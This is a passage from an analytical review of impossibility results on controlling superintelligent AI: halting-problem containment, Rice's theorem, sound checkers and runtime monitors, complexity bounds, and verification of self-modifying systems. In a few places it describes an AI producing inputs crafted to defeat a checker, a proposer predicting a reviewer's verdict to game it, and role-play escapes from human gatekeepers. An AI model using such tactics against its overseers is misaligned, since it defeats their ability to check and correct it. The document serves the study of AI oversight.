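He also proposes that capability and control form a complementary pair, like position and momentum in quantum mechanics. Position and momentum satisfy the inequality Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2, where Δx and Δp are the uncertainties of the two quantities and ħ is a constant of nature. Yampolskiy offers no inequality for capability and control, so this is an analogy and cannot be used to calculate how much control is lost for a given gain in capability.

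### Arguments from superior intelligence

Elsewhere in the paper, Yampolskiy gives arguments that do refer to a level of intelligence. One is a proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence. He argues that if a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

This argument applies once a system is more intelligent than humans, but it only rules out accurately predicting all of the system's decisions. An overseer may need to know much less, for example whether the system will try to change its own access rights. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that the proof does not rule out predictions that are imperfect but precise enough. They do not consider the proof fully rigorous, because it relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence.

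Yampolskiy also argues that because a human mind has finitely many possible states, some possible minds have too many states for any human to understand them fully. This sets a threshold in number of states, which doesn't measure capability. A mechanical counter with enough wheels has more possible readings than a brain has states, but a child can predict its next reading.

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to derive uncontrollability from definitions alone:

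1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who controls it must in some way limit what it can do.
3. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is.
4. A human who controlled it would therefore be at least as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the definition.

The argument is valid, but its third step already contains almost the whole conclusion. Rudnick discusses a fungus, *Ophiocordyceps*, that makes infected ants bite onto leaves. The fungus controls an animal more intelligent than itself, so Rudnick restricts the third step to superintelligences. The restricted step is that nothing less intelligent can limit a superintelligence, which a doubter would want him to prove. Yampolskiy relies on much the same premise when he writes that "whoever is more intelligent will be in control".

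### Impossibility theorems from other fields

Much of Yampolskiy's paper surveys limits in thirteen fields, including economics, physics and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He reasons by reduction, arguing that if controlling AI requires solving an unsolvable problem, then nobody can control AI. This reasoning is valid, but it needs a proof, for each theorem, that control requires what the theorem rules out. In most cases Yampolskiy quotes the result without giving that proof.

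Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to compute what humanity as a whole prefers. But engineers deciding whether to approve a rewrite do not need such a ranking, and parliaments oversee governments even though Arrow's theorem applies to their votes too.

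Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist David Wolpert, who studied devices that observe, predict and control, and found that no two distinguishable devices "can control each other". This rules out mutual control, but it does not prevent one device from controlling the other, which is all that oversight needs.

Yampolskiy treats the theorems as cumulative evidence, and writes that a solution to the control problem would imply that several established results are wrong. That follows only if the reductions hold. Theorems that each rule out perfect performance do not together rule out adequate performance. Mathematicians have proved that no flat map of the Earth can show every distance correctly, but sailors still navigate with flat maps. The theorems also overlap. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the vast majority of the results in the largest logical group rest on one theorem by the mathematician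 William Lawvere, a general form of the self-reference argument that Turing used for the halting problem.

Their survey is more cautious than the 2022 paper. They sort impossibility results into five categories according to what causes the difficulty:

| Category | Source of the difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Some questions are beyond any fixed program or set of axioms | Turing's halting result |
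| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | Working out a person's preferences from behaviour alone |
| Induction | Limited experience fits many different models | "No free lunch" theorems, by which all learning methods do equally well averaged over all possible problems |
| Trade-offs | Desirable properties conflict | Arrow's theorem |
| Intractability | A solution exists in principle but needs too much time or memory | Mathematical proofs too long for a person to survey |

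Brcic and Yampolskiy find that some of the theorems are too specific to be widely useful and that others rest on implicit assumptions. They regard the deductive results as the most damning for AI safety, but conclude that these rule out only 100% guarantees and that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable".

In 2024 Yampolskiy published a book called *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. The table in his earlier survey with Brcic lists unexplainability as not proved, and unpredictability and uncontrollability as proved without full rigour.

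Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has objected to arguments of this kind that people can design the machine they will have to control, rather than having it arrive from outer space. This matters for Rice's theorem, which is about arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy agrees in theory but replies that, in practice, the first general AI will probably be an arbitrary one. He estimates that about 1% of researchers are safety-minded, because a leading machine-learning conference may attract 10,000 people and its safety workshop 100. Even if each of them is ten times as productive as other researchers, they have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI.

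Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build such a system or how. The reply also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem, which is about whether one method can check every possible program. A program whose developers never thought about safety may be harder to check, but it is still one particular program, and the theorem doesn't rule out checking it.

### Whether partial safety is worth anything

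Even if all the proofs worked, people might still be able to oversee a superintelligence with a small chance of error. Yampolskiy rules this out with his premise that there is no such thing as partial safety where extinction is possible. But he contradicts that premise at the end of the paper, where he writes that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts" and that this is a lot better than doing nothing.

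People judge other catastrophic risks by how likely they are. Nobody can guarantee that an accidental nuclear launch will never happen, but it matters enormously whether the annual chance is one in a hundred or one in a million. Small risks add up when a system rewrites itself many times, so an overseer has to know how low the error rate must be. To reach his conclusion from this accumulating risk, Yampolskiy would have to show that people cannot get the error rate below that level, but none of his proofs contains an error rate.

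Yampolskiy predicts that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail. He had earlier proposed the same rule for security systems in general, adding, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer". No observation could refute this rule, because a system that still works can always fail later. The rule also doesn't specify when a mechanism will fail, although failure after a week and failure after a million years would be very different for the people who depend on it.

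Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, accepts Yampolskiy's order to disobey as proof that explicit control is impossible, and agrees that no one can completely control a self-improving superintelligence. But Haider recommends managing the risk through monitoring and human review, with a small error rate. Haider and Yampolskiy agree about the mathematics but differ over whether that error rate is tolerable.

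### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy replies to optimists that none of them has proved control possible, and his review of their statements finds mostly personal opinions. Tobias Baumann, for example, put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at 80 to 90%, partly because designers can choose the system's structure and need only one approach that works. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it is impossible, unless they produce a proof of impossibility. Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on anyone who claims a solution exists, and says that only a mathematical proof that safe AI is at least theoretically possible could definitively refute his findings.

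Baumann's percentages are not proof. Yampolskiy's position is sensible as a rule about what to build. Regulators expect a drug company to show that its product is safe before selling it, and governments could hold the developers of a superintelligence to a similar standard. Yampolskiy suggests considering limited moratoriums and partial bans. He also suggests investigating collections of powerful but narrow systems, which he thinks people could control more easily than a single general one.

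This rule does not establish whether control is possible. If neither side has a proof, the question is open, and Yampolskiy writes near the start of his paper that nobody knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence". Critics can refute his argument by finding a step that fails, without proving that control is possible. Mathematicians regularly reject faulty proofs of famous conjectures without settling the conjectures.

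Yampolskiy also says that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before investing resources in it. But work on an unsolvable problem can still succeed in particular cases. For example, researchers determined which five-state Turing machines halt, although the general halting problem is unsolvable.

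## Undecidability: why no program can check every program

The impossibility theorem about superintelligence that journalists report most often is an application of the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues start from a best case, in which engineers have perfectly confined a superintelligence and experts are testing it to decide whether to let it out. They ask whether the experts could guarantee that it is harmless, and prove that no program can decide for every system whether that system is harmless.

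### How the proof works

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, which may describe the whole state of the world. It returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) calls Harm and allows the run only if Harm returns FALSE. Control is easy to write once Harm exists, so containment depends on whether anyone can write a version of Harm that always finishes and is always right.

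To show that nobody can, they construct another program, HaltHarm(T, I), whose input is a Turing machine T together with an input I for that machine. HaltHarm has two lines. It executes T(I), and then it executes HarmHumans(), an explicit operation that harms people and takes a finite time. The proof runs as follows:

1. Executing T(I) cannot hurt anyone, because a Turing machine only writes on its own tape.
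2. HaltHarm reaches its second line only if T(I) halts. It therefore harms humans if T(I) halts, and otherwise runs harmlessly for ever.
3. Suppose that someone has written Harm. Given HaltHarm and the input (T, I), it returns TRUE exactly when T(I) halts.
4. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm does not exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the difficulty without self-reference. A program a few lines long, which any programmer can read, checks whether each even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that is not, it opens a safe that it must never open. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, and the program will pass every test that people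 can feasibly run, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

### The step from programs to superintelligence

HaltHarm is not a superintelligence, so Alfonseca and colleagues need a further premise to apply their argument to one. Their Assumption 2 is that a superintelligence's program R can simulate any Turing machine, that its input D can include any input to such a machine, and that R's programming language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They justify this by saying that both R and the state of the world are "arbitrarily complex". From this assumption, they conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem.

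Assumption 2 is only about what R is able to do, so a system can satisfy it without ever causing harm. For example, an AI system might simulate any Turing machine on request but never call HarmHumans(), whatever the simulation produces. The correct answer for this system is FALSE on every input, and a checker for it needs only one line. The theorem applies to a single AI system only if that system also obeys orders such as "run this program, and if it stops, harm someone". No algorithm could then predict, for every possible order, whether harm would follow. But the system's willingness to obey such orders would be a much simpler reason not to release it.

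The only capability the theorem assumes is Turing-completeness, which ordinary programming languages already have. If the theorem ruled out oversight of a superintelligence, it would also rule out oversight of payroll software. Alfonseca and colleagues nearly make this point when they note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but people are still confident, for all practical purposes, that it won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because learning systems are harder to predict, but they write that computability theory "cannot answer this question". Their reason for treating superintelligence as a special case is therefore separate from the theorem.

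### Rice's theorem

The undecidability of HaltHarm is a special case of Rice's theorem, which states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defines a property as semantic if it depends only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does.

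The proof replaces HarmHumans() with a program that has the property being checked. Let P be a non-trivial semantic property, and suppose that a program that runs for ever on every input lacks it. (If such a program has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P.) Because P is non-trivial, some program Q has it. Given T and I, let N be the program that takes an input x, runs T(I), and then runs Q on x. If T(I) halts, N gives the same outputs as Q, so it has P. If T(I) runs for ever, N never gives an output, so it lacks P. A checker for P could therefore be used to determine whether T(I) halts. If Q harms people, N is essentially HaltHarm.

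Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the word "semantic" and state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine. That is too broad, since having exactly 100 states is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by counting. They use this version to argue that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because "display superintelligence" would be an undecidable property.

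Fox objects that intelligence is probably not semantic, because speed matters. People would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, even if the answers had been the same. Any definition of intelligence that sets a time limit excludes slow copies of intelligent programs, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Fox makes a similar point about containment. He requires a contained machine to leak no dangerous information in its output or during its computation. A machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then produce the same output as a contained machine, but anyone watching the tape could read the secret. He concludes that it is still open whether intelligence and containment are decidable.

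Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but his objection hardly weakens the main result. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that Harm is impossible directly from the halting problem, without Rice's theorem, and Fox grants that containment is undecidable if it depends only on a machine's outputs. Direct proofs also work for many properties that are not semantic. Given an intelligent program Q, we can write a program N that, on an input of length n, first simulates n steps of T(I). If T(I) has halted by then, N loops forever, and otherwise it answers as Q would. If T(I) never halts, N gives all of Q's answers after a short delay, but if T(I) does halt, N freezes on every input beyond a certain length. If a definition of intelligence allows the short delay but excludes programs that freeze on all long inputs, a checker for that definition would solve the halting problem. Intelligence in this sense is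 therefore undecidable, even though the definition includes a time limit.

Fox expects containment to be undecidable, partly because of Yudkowsky's role-playing experiments. Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a text chat and persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games. These results are a reason to worry about human gatekeepers, but they aren't evidence about what programs can compute.

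### Checkers that raise false alarms

Control must both block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A sound verifier only has to block the harmful runs, so the theorem does not rule one out, but the verifier will also block some harmless runs.

Pérez-Acle shows that these false alarms never disappear completely. He imagines a gatekeeper whose rulebook certifies programs as safe, based on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For any sound rulebook, he constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe and the rulebook would be unsound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never succeeds and the program never opens the safe. The program is thus safe but uncertified, and its code is only slightly longer than the rulebook's.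 Adding a rule to certify this program produces a new rulebook, and the same construction then gives another safe program that the new rulebook does not certify.

These omissions may not matter much in practice, because nobody needs a program whose only job is to look for its own certificate. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, not a classification of every program. It doesn't matter whether other safe programs are on the list. The halting problem therefore does not settle whether engineers can prove the safety of the programs they need.

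A gatekeeper can also act while a program is running. Control has to decide before the run begins, but a monitor could execute HaltHarm and intervene only when execution reaches HarmHumans(). T(I) could run indefinitely, and nobody would be harmed. This works because HarmHumans() is an explicit operation that the monitor can recognise. Real harm may come from a series of actions that each look harmless, such as a hundred small bank transfers, and the monitor would then have to detect the pattern in time.

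How much a gatekeeper can learn by watching also depends on the rule. Pérez-Acle compares three rules and asks, for each of them, whether some method eventually catches every program that breaks it and whether some method eventually clears every program that obeys it, without ever making a mistake:

| Rule | Catches every breach? | Clears every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
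| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program was given | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

By running each program and waiting, a gatekeeper can catch every one that opens the safe. In the case of the secrets, one run may publish a word while the other stays silent, and the gatekeeper cannot always tell whether the silent run has finished or is just slow. Similarly, no finite wait can show that a program will never answer a request. His general result is that a method can confirm a fact about a program's visible behaviour only if some finite record of that behaviour settles it, so a method can confirm that a program has opened the safe but not that it never will.

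Alfonseca and colleagues allow for a small error rate, but the errors need not include any harmful approvals, since a sound verifier's only errors are false alarms. Pérez-Acle shows that no randomised checker can have a small chance of error on every program. If a randomised checker were right with probability at least 2/3 on every program, it could be converted into a deterministic checker that is always right, which is impossible. A low error rate can therefore only be an average over some collection of programs, and it depends on how many hard ones the collection contains.

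Pérez-Acle tried 2.2 million random programs and found that hard cases were rare. He describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". However, an AI system that knows how the checker works could produce hard cases on purpose. A sound checker would reject them, so people would lose some useful work, but the system would not get a harmful program past the checker this way.

### Engineers choose which program to build

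CSER's main reply is correct. A theorem about arbitrary programs does not prevent people from checking a particular one. CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and that engineers almost never have to ask whether their programs will halt. In support of Assumption 2, Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER answers that being able to carry out any program by hand does not make people unpredictable in principle, since they choose what to compute for reasons. It expects that a superintelligence would likewise run programs that help with its task and are likely to end.

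Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that particular programs can still be checked. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software is correct, works in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling. But they argue that it works only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", whereas a superintelligence is written in a Turing-complete language, has powerful sensors and takes the state of the world as its input. They think a superintelligence must have these features if it is to help people with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

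The point about language is weak, because CSER cites a proof that an operating system is correctly implemented, and programmers write operating systems in Turing-complete languages. The point about inputs is much stronger. Engineers need a model of the railway to prove that a scheduling program never sends two trains onto the same piece of track. Proving that a plan against an epidemic will harm nobody would require a model of society and an exact definition of harm, and they have neither. But this difficulty would remain even if someone could solve the halting problem. CSER grants that programs can be too complex to predict in practice and calls their unintended consequences "a great potential source of risk".

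When the technology site Motherboard reported on an early version of the paper, it raised the possibility of making an algorithm behave properly from the start, even if no other algorithm can predict what it will do. Alfonseca replied that he believed it would not be feasible to ensure that a superintelligent AI never harms humans. He may be right, but his theorem does not prove it.

### Building systems from proved parts

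Some computer scientists accept the theorem and draw conclusions from it about how AI should be designed. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose that engineers start with a few components proven to have the desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. Every finite combination then also has the property, so engineers can build an unlimited number of systems they know to be aligned without needing a checker for arbitrary programs.

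They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network always does, because it performs a fixed number of operations. Suppose its inputs are L bits long and engineers have a judge function J(i, o), which returns TRUE if output o is acceptable for input i. The engineers could run the network on all 2^L inputs and apply J to each output, which makes it decidable whether the network is aligned. Melo and colleagues recommend a method that takes less computation, which is to run J on each output as the network produces it and replace any output that fails with one already known to be acceptable. Like the monitor that stops HaltHarm at its second line, this filter does not have to predict what the program will do.

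Loops can undo the guarantee. A chatbot produces text until it generates a stop signal, which might never come, so developers cap the number of steps. An AI agent calls such a model repeatedly, and this outer loop may run forever even if every call ends. Melo and colleagues therefore propose adding a counter that stops the whole system after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function in which the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward. The counter is safer because it stops the system even if the system is bad at maximising its utility.

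Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always halts can still be misaligned, and that their filter works only if someone can write J, which they treat as a separate problem. A judge that evaluates one output at a time could also approve every step of a harmful plan if each step looks acceptable on its own.

Their claim that halting makes alignment decidable also depends on limiting the inputs. A version of the Goldbach program could take one even number greater than 2, open the safe if that number is not the sum of two primes, and then stop. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it is safe on all of them means settling Goldbach's conjecture. If inputs are limited to L bits, there are finitely many cases, and a checker can in principle go through them all.

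### When a finite check takes too long

A check that is possible in principle can still take too much work to carry out. Inputs of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, allow roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can try them all, so engineers need a method that doesn't require going through every case. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives reasons to doubt that such a method exists for every system.

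Chess illustrates the difficulty. An ordinary board allows about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so a computer could in principle find perfect play by working backwards from the final positions. To see how the work grows, theorists study generalised chess on an n × n board and ask whether the player to move can force a win. If the rules cap the length of a game at some polynomial in n, such as n³ moves, a program can search all possible games while storing only the line of play it is examining. It then needs little memory but may need an astronomical amount of time. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Generalised chess is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in this class. A fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists,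 although nobody has proved it.

Deciding whether a program with a fixed amount of memory can ever reach a forbidden state is also PSPACE-hard. If P ≠ PSPACE, as is commonly believed, no checker is both always right and reasonably fast on every such program. Melo and colleagues' proposal therefore replaces an impossible task with one that may take hopelessly long, and they concede that a decidable question may still be intractable.

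Pérez-Acle proves a related bound that does not rest on an unproved belief. In his setting, programs may run for at most T steps, and a checker must say whether a program will open the safe in that time. He constructs a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction the checker makes before the time is up is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore run for a number of steps roughly proportional to T on this program, even though the program's code is only about as long as the number T written in binary. In the worst case, checking a program in advance saves little or no time compared with running it for the full T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation. Melo and colleagues mention 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, but at a billion steps a second, 2⁸⁰ steps take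 about 38 million years.

The same trick gives a bound on memory. A checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must itself have more than about m bits, as Pérez-Acle shows, because otherwise one of those programs could run the checker and contradict it. This is the closest that results of this kind come to a threshold for oversight, since it compares the size of the overseer with the size of the system. But memory is not capability, and the bound applies only to a checker that must be right about every program of a given size. A small checker can still be right about a large program with a simple structure. (Whether people can check a stronger system with an AI's help is a separate question, covered in "Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system".)

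A worst-case bound means that every method is slow or wrong on some programs. It does not establish whether the programs engineers will want to check are among them. Chess players can learn to force a win with a king and queen against a lone king without searching 10⁴⁴ positions. Engineers can divide a system into small parts with separate proofs and restrict what each part can change. They can also require every new piece of code to come with a proof of its safety, because checking a written proof is usually much quicker than finding one. The theory of PSPACE does not imply that a system designed this way is hard to check.

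It also doesn't follow that anyone can build a highly capable AI in this way. Developers train today's large neural networks on data rather than assembling them from parts with proved properties. Melo and colleagues present their proposal as a research direction, report no experiment, and plan to apply it to large language models. Even if they succeed, engineers will still have to keep the system checkable when it starts to rewrite itself.

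## Self-modification: whether safety can be shown to survive a rewrite

If engineers prove that an AI system is safe and the system then writes its successor, their proof covers only the old program, so they need a separate reason to believe that the new one is safe. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can supply such a reason in general, and that only a system that has stopped changing can keep its safety certificate. His paper is a June 2026 preprint, so its proofs need more checking than those of the classical theorems it uses.

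### A rule that turns programs into programs

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a function Φ that takes the code of a program x and returns the code of its successor, Φ(x). Applying Φ repeatedly gives each later successor. Φ can be almost any rule that is computable and always finishes. A safety property P is a set of functions, and a program is safe if the function it computes belongs to P.

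His main result needs two conditions. Φ must be "semantically well-defined", meaning that if two programs compute the same function, their successors also compute the same function. It must also be "P-disruptive", which requires that:

- a program that never gives any output is unsafe, and so is its successor;
- at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

According to Theorem 7, under these conditions no algorithm can determine, for every program x, whether Φ preserves x's safety status. Φ preserves it if x and Φ(x) are both safe or both unsafe.

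The proof defines Q as the set of functions whose status Φ preserves. Because Φ is semantically well-defined, whether a program belongs to Q depends only on what it computes. Q includes the function with no outputs, which is unsafe both before and after the rewrite, but excludes the safe program with an unsafe successor. Q is therefore a non-trivial semantic property, so it is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

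This proof is correct, but it addresses a slightly different problem from the one engineers face. An unsafe program that stays unsafe counts as preserved, so the algorithm must in effect determine whether x itself was safe. Engineers who have already verified x need to know only whether its successor is safe.

### When engineers already know that the present version is safe

Gumbau Mezquita addresses their question in Corollary 4, which states that under the conditions of Theorem 7, no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and determine whether the next version will be safe. Gumbau Mezquita writes that the corollary follows immediately, because such an algorithm would also decide the question in Theorem 7. It would not, because it only handles programs known to be safe, and an algorithm for Theorem 7 has to be right about unsafe programs too.

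The example he gives to show that P-disruptive rules exist refutes Corollary 4 as stated. In it, a program is safe if it has the property P of giving an output on every input. On input 0, Φ(x) does whatever x does, and on every other input it runs forever. The successor of any safe program therefore gives no output on input 1, so it is unsafe. An algorithm that always answers "the next version will be unsafe" is right about every safe program, although Corollary 4 implies that no algorithm can be. Theorem 7 still holds for this rule, but only because no algorithm can tell which programs were safe to begin with.

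The corollary is true for some other rules. Let the safety property P be returning 0 on input 0, and let Φ(x), the successor of x, be the program that ignores its own input, runs x on input 1, and returns 0 if that run ends. For any Turing machine T and input I, a programmer can write a program that returns 0 on input 0 and runs T(I) on input 1. This program is safe, but its successor is safe if and only if T(I) halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether the successor of a safe program is safe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

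The answer therefore depends on the rule:

| Safety property | What the successor of x does | If x is safe, is its successor safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an output on every input | Copies x on input 0 and runs forever on all other inputs | Never |
| Returns 0 on input 0 | Runs x on input 1, then returns 0 | No algorithm can always tell |
| Returns 0 on input 0 | Returns 0 on input 0 and adds 1 to x's output on all other inputs | Always |

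The last rule is outside Theorem 7, because no safe program has an unsafe successor.

Corollary 4 also contains a broader claim, which Gumbau Mezquita calls the Safety-Generality Dichotomy. He writes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general. This claim is also false, even for rules that meet his conditions. A counterexample combines the last two rows of the table. On input 0, the successor runs x on input 1 and then returns 0. On every other input, it returns x's output plus 1. The rule is P-disruptive, because a safe program that runs forever on input 1 has an unsafe successor. Suppose the initial program returns 0 on input 0 and 1 on every other input. After t rewrites, the system returns 0 on input 0 and t + 1 on every other input. Every version halts on input 1, so every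 successor returns 0 on input 0. This short induction proves that every version is safe, although no two versions compute the same function.

The system can even be Turing-complete. The initial program could simulate a universal machine on every input from 2 up, and the induction would not change, because it uses only inputs 0 and 1.

A single counterexample refutes a claim about every disruptive rule, even though nobody would want to run an AI by any of these rules and returning 0 on input 0 is a very weak notion of safety. Some modification rules still make the safety of the next version unpredictable, so engineers have a reason to choose the rule carefully. Gumbau Mezquita accepts part of this when he discusses containment. He writes that if designers allow the system only a small, fixed set of changes, Φ may not be P-disruptive, and Theorem 7 then does not apply. He says that this restriction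 sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement, but he does not prove how much.

The condition that Φ be semantically well-defined also excludes some of what people mean by self-improvement. Suppose Φ gives each version one hour to design its successor. A fast version may find a better design than a slow version that computes the same function. Their successors would then compute different functions, so Theorem 7 does not cover this rule. A rewrite that only makes a system a thousand times faster meets the condition, but it counts as no change because the outputs stay the same. A system that kept getting faster forever but changed in no other way would count as having stopped evolving. Its certificate would remain valid as long as P is only about outputs, but engineers might well think that a system that acts a thousand times faster needs a new review.

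### A rewrite that depends on the verdict

So far Φ has not included the people or programs that review its results. *The Self-Improvement Problem* models the reviewer as a gate V, which takes the present program p and a proposed successor q, always finishes, and either approves or rejects q. A program scores 1 if it returns 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A perfect gate would approve q exactly when q scores higher than p.

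Suppose p returns 0, and let q be the program that runs V on the pair (p, q), returns 0 if V approves, and returns 1 if V rejects. A program can refer to its own code in this way by Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability. V is wrong either way, because q returns 0 and is no improvement if V approves it, but returns 1 and is an improvement if V rejects it.

Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. A search program that only has to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one still fails on some such list, for a similar reason.

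Rejecting q does little damage, because the gate is still sound and misses only one improvement, returning 1 instead of 0. The construction also fails under a time limit. Suppose the gate considers at most B proposals and scores each by running it for at most T steps. The gate itself then takes more than T steps, so a proposal that runs the gate cannot finish in time and scores 0. Within these limits, a search can find an improvement whenever there is one, without ever accepting a false one. But these are improvements in the time-limited score, which may differ from what people want.

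*The Self-Improvement Problem* notes that its theorems cover only procedures that a computer can carry out, so they do not apply to a gate that consults a human. The theorems therefore do not rule out human review, but that is not evidence that human review works better than a computable procedure. A system that could reliably predict the engineers' verdict could use the same trick on them, and their best response would be to reject any rewrite whose behaviour depends on their decision.

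### Rewrites that come with a proof

Engineers can avoid judging arbitrary rewrites by requiring the system to prove that each one is safe. Computer scientists developed this idea in the 1990s as proof-carrying code, a way to run programs from untrusted sources. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a stated rule, such as never writing outside its own memory. The recipient runs a checker that goes through the proof line by line. Finding the proof may be very hard, but that is the supplier's job, and the checker can be short enough for people to verify.

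For a self-improving AI, the present version is the supplier and its successor is the program. The AI might get better at finding proofs as it improves, and the checker need not become more complicated. The engineers would have to trust the checker, the rule and the mathematical description of the computer, but not the AI that wrote the proof.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system under this regime cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. That is true, and it may be a serious limitation. He also writes that proof-carrying code does not address the logical problem in Theorem 7, because there is no general guarantee that each new check is correct. This is mistaken if the proof system is sound, because whether a given text is a valid proof is decidable, and a valid proof guarantees the property it proves. The effect of undecidability is that the checker rejects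 some safe rewrites for lack of a proof.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it is likely to achieve its goals.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that a machine this cautious misses infinitely many real improvements. With the score used above, q improves on p if q returns 1 on input 0 and p does not. One way for p to fail is to run forever, and no sound proof system can prove this about every program that runs forever. The machine may still find infinitely many other improvements, and the theorem does not establish how valuable the missed ones are.

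A Gödel machine proves that a rewrite will increase its utility, but not that the rewrite is safe. If its utility function leaves out something that people care about, the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. Engineers could also require a proof that the rewrite obeys a safety rule, but they would first have to write the rule in mathematical form. A better proof searcher does not remove this difficulty, which also arose for the epidemic plan in the previous section.

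Developers of self-improving systems have mostly given up on proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) surveys such systems and finds that they rely on statistical checks instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the code that organises its own work, but it judges the results by external benchmarks and criteria that engineers wrote. It has none of the guarantees of the original Gödel machine. The results on provable rewrites therefore describe a possible way to build self-improving AI rather than current practice.

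### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A system that demands proofs runs into trouble when its successor is to reason in the same way. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano Arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". Such a theory can express □φ, because proofs can be encoded as numbers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states the theorem as follows, where ⊢ means "proves":

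if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T can prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, since people who trust T believe the implication for every φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.
2. Add the assumption "φ is false" to T. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ.
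3. If T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent.
5. Since "φ is false" contradicts T, T proves φ.

Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same rule, also using T, but searches for proofs much faster, it must prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The successor will take an action b only after proving "b is safe" in T, so the original AI needs to show that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for those actions that T can already prove safe one by one.

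The AI would therefore have to find a safety proof for everything its successor might do, which is the work the successor was meant to take over. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) similarly concludes that any system that tries to verify itself cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They were looking for agents that "tile", meaning that each agent approves the construction of a similar agent with similar goals. They also wanted an agent to be able to approve a successor without predicting its individual actions, since there is little point in building a more intelligent system if you already know everything it will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate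 Soares, who use the term Vingean reflection for how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

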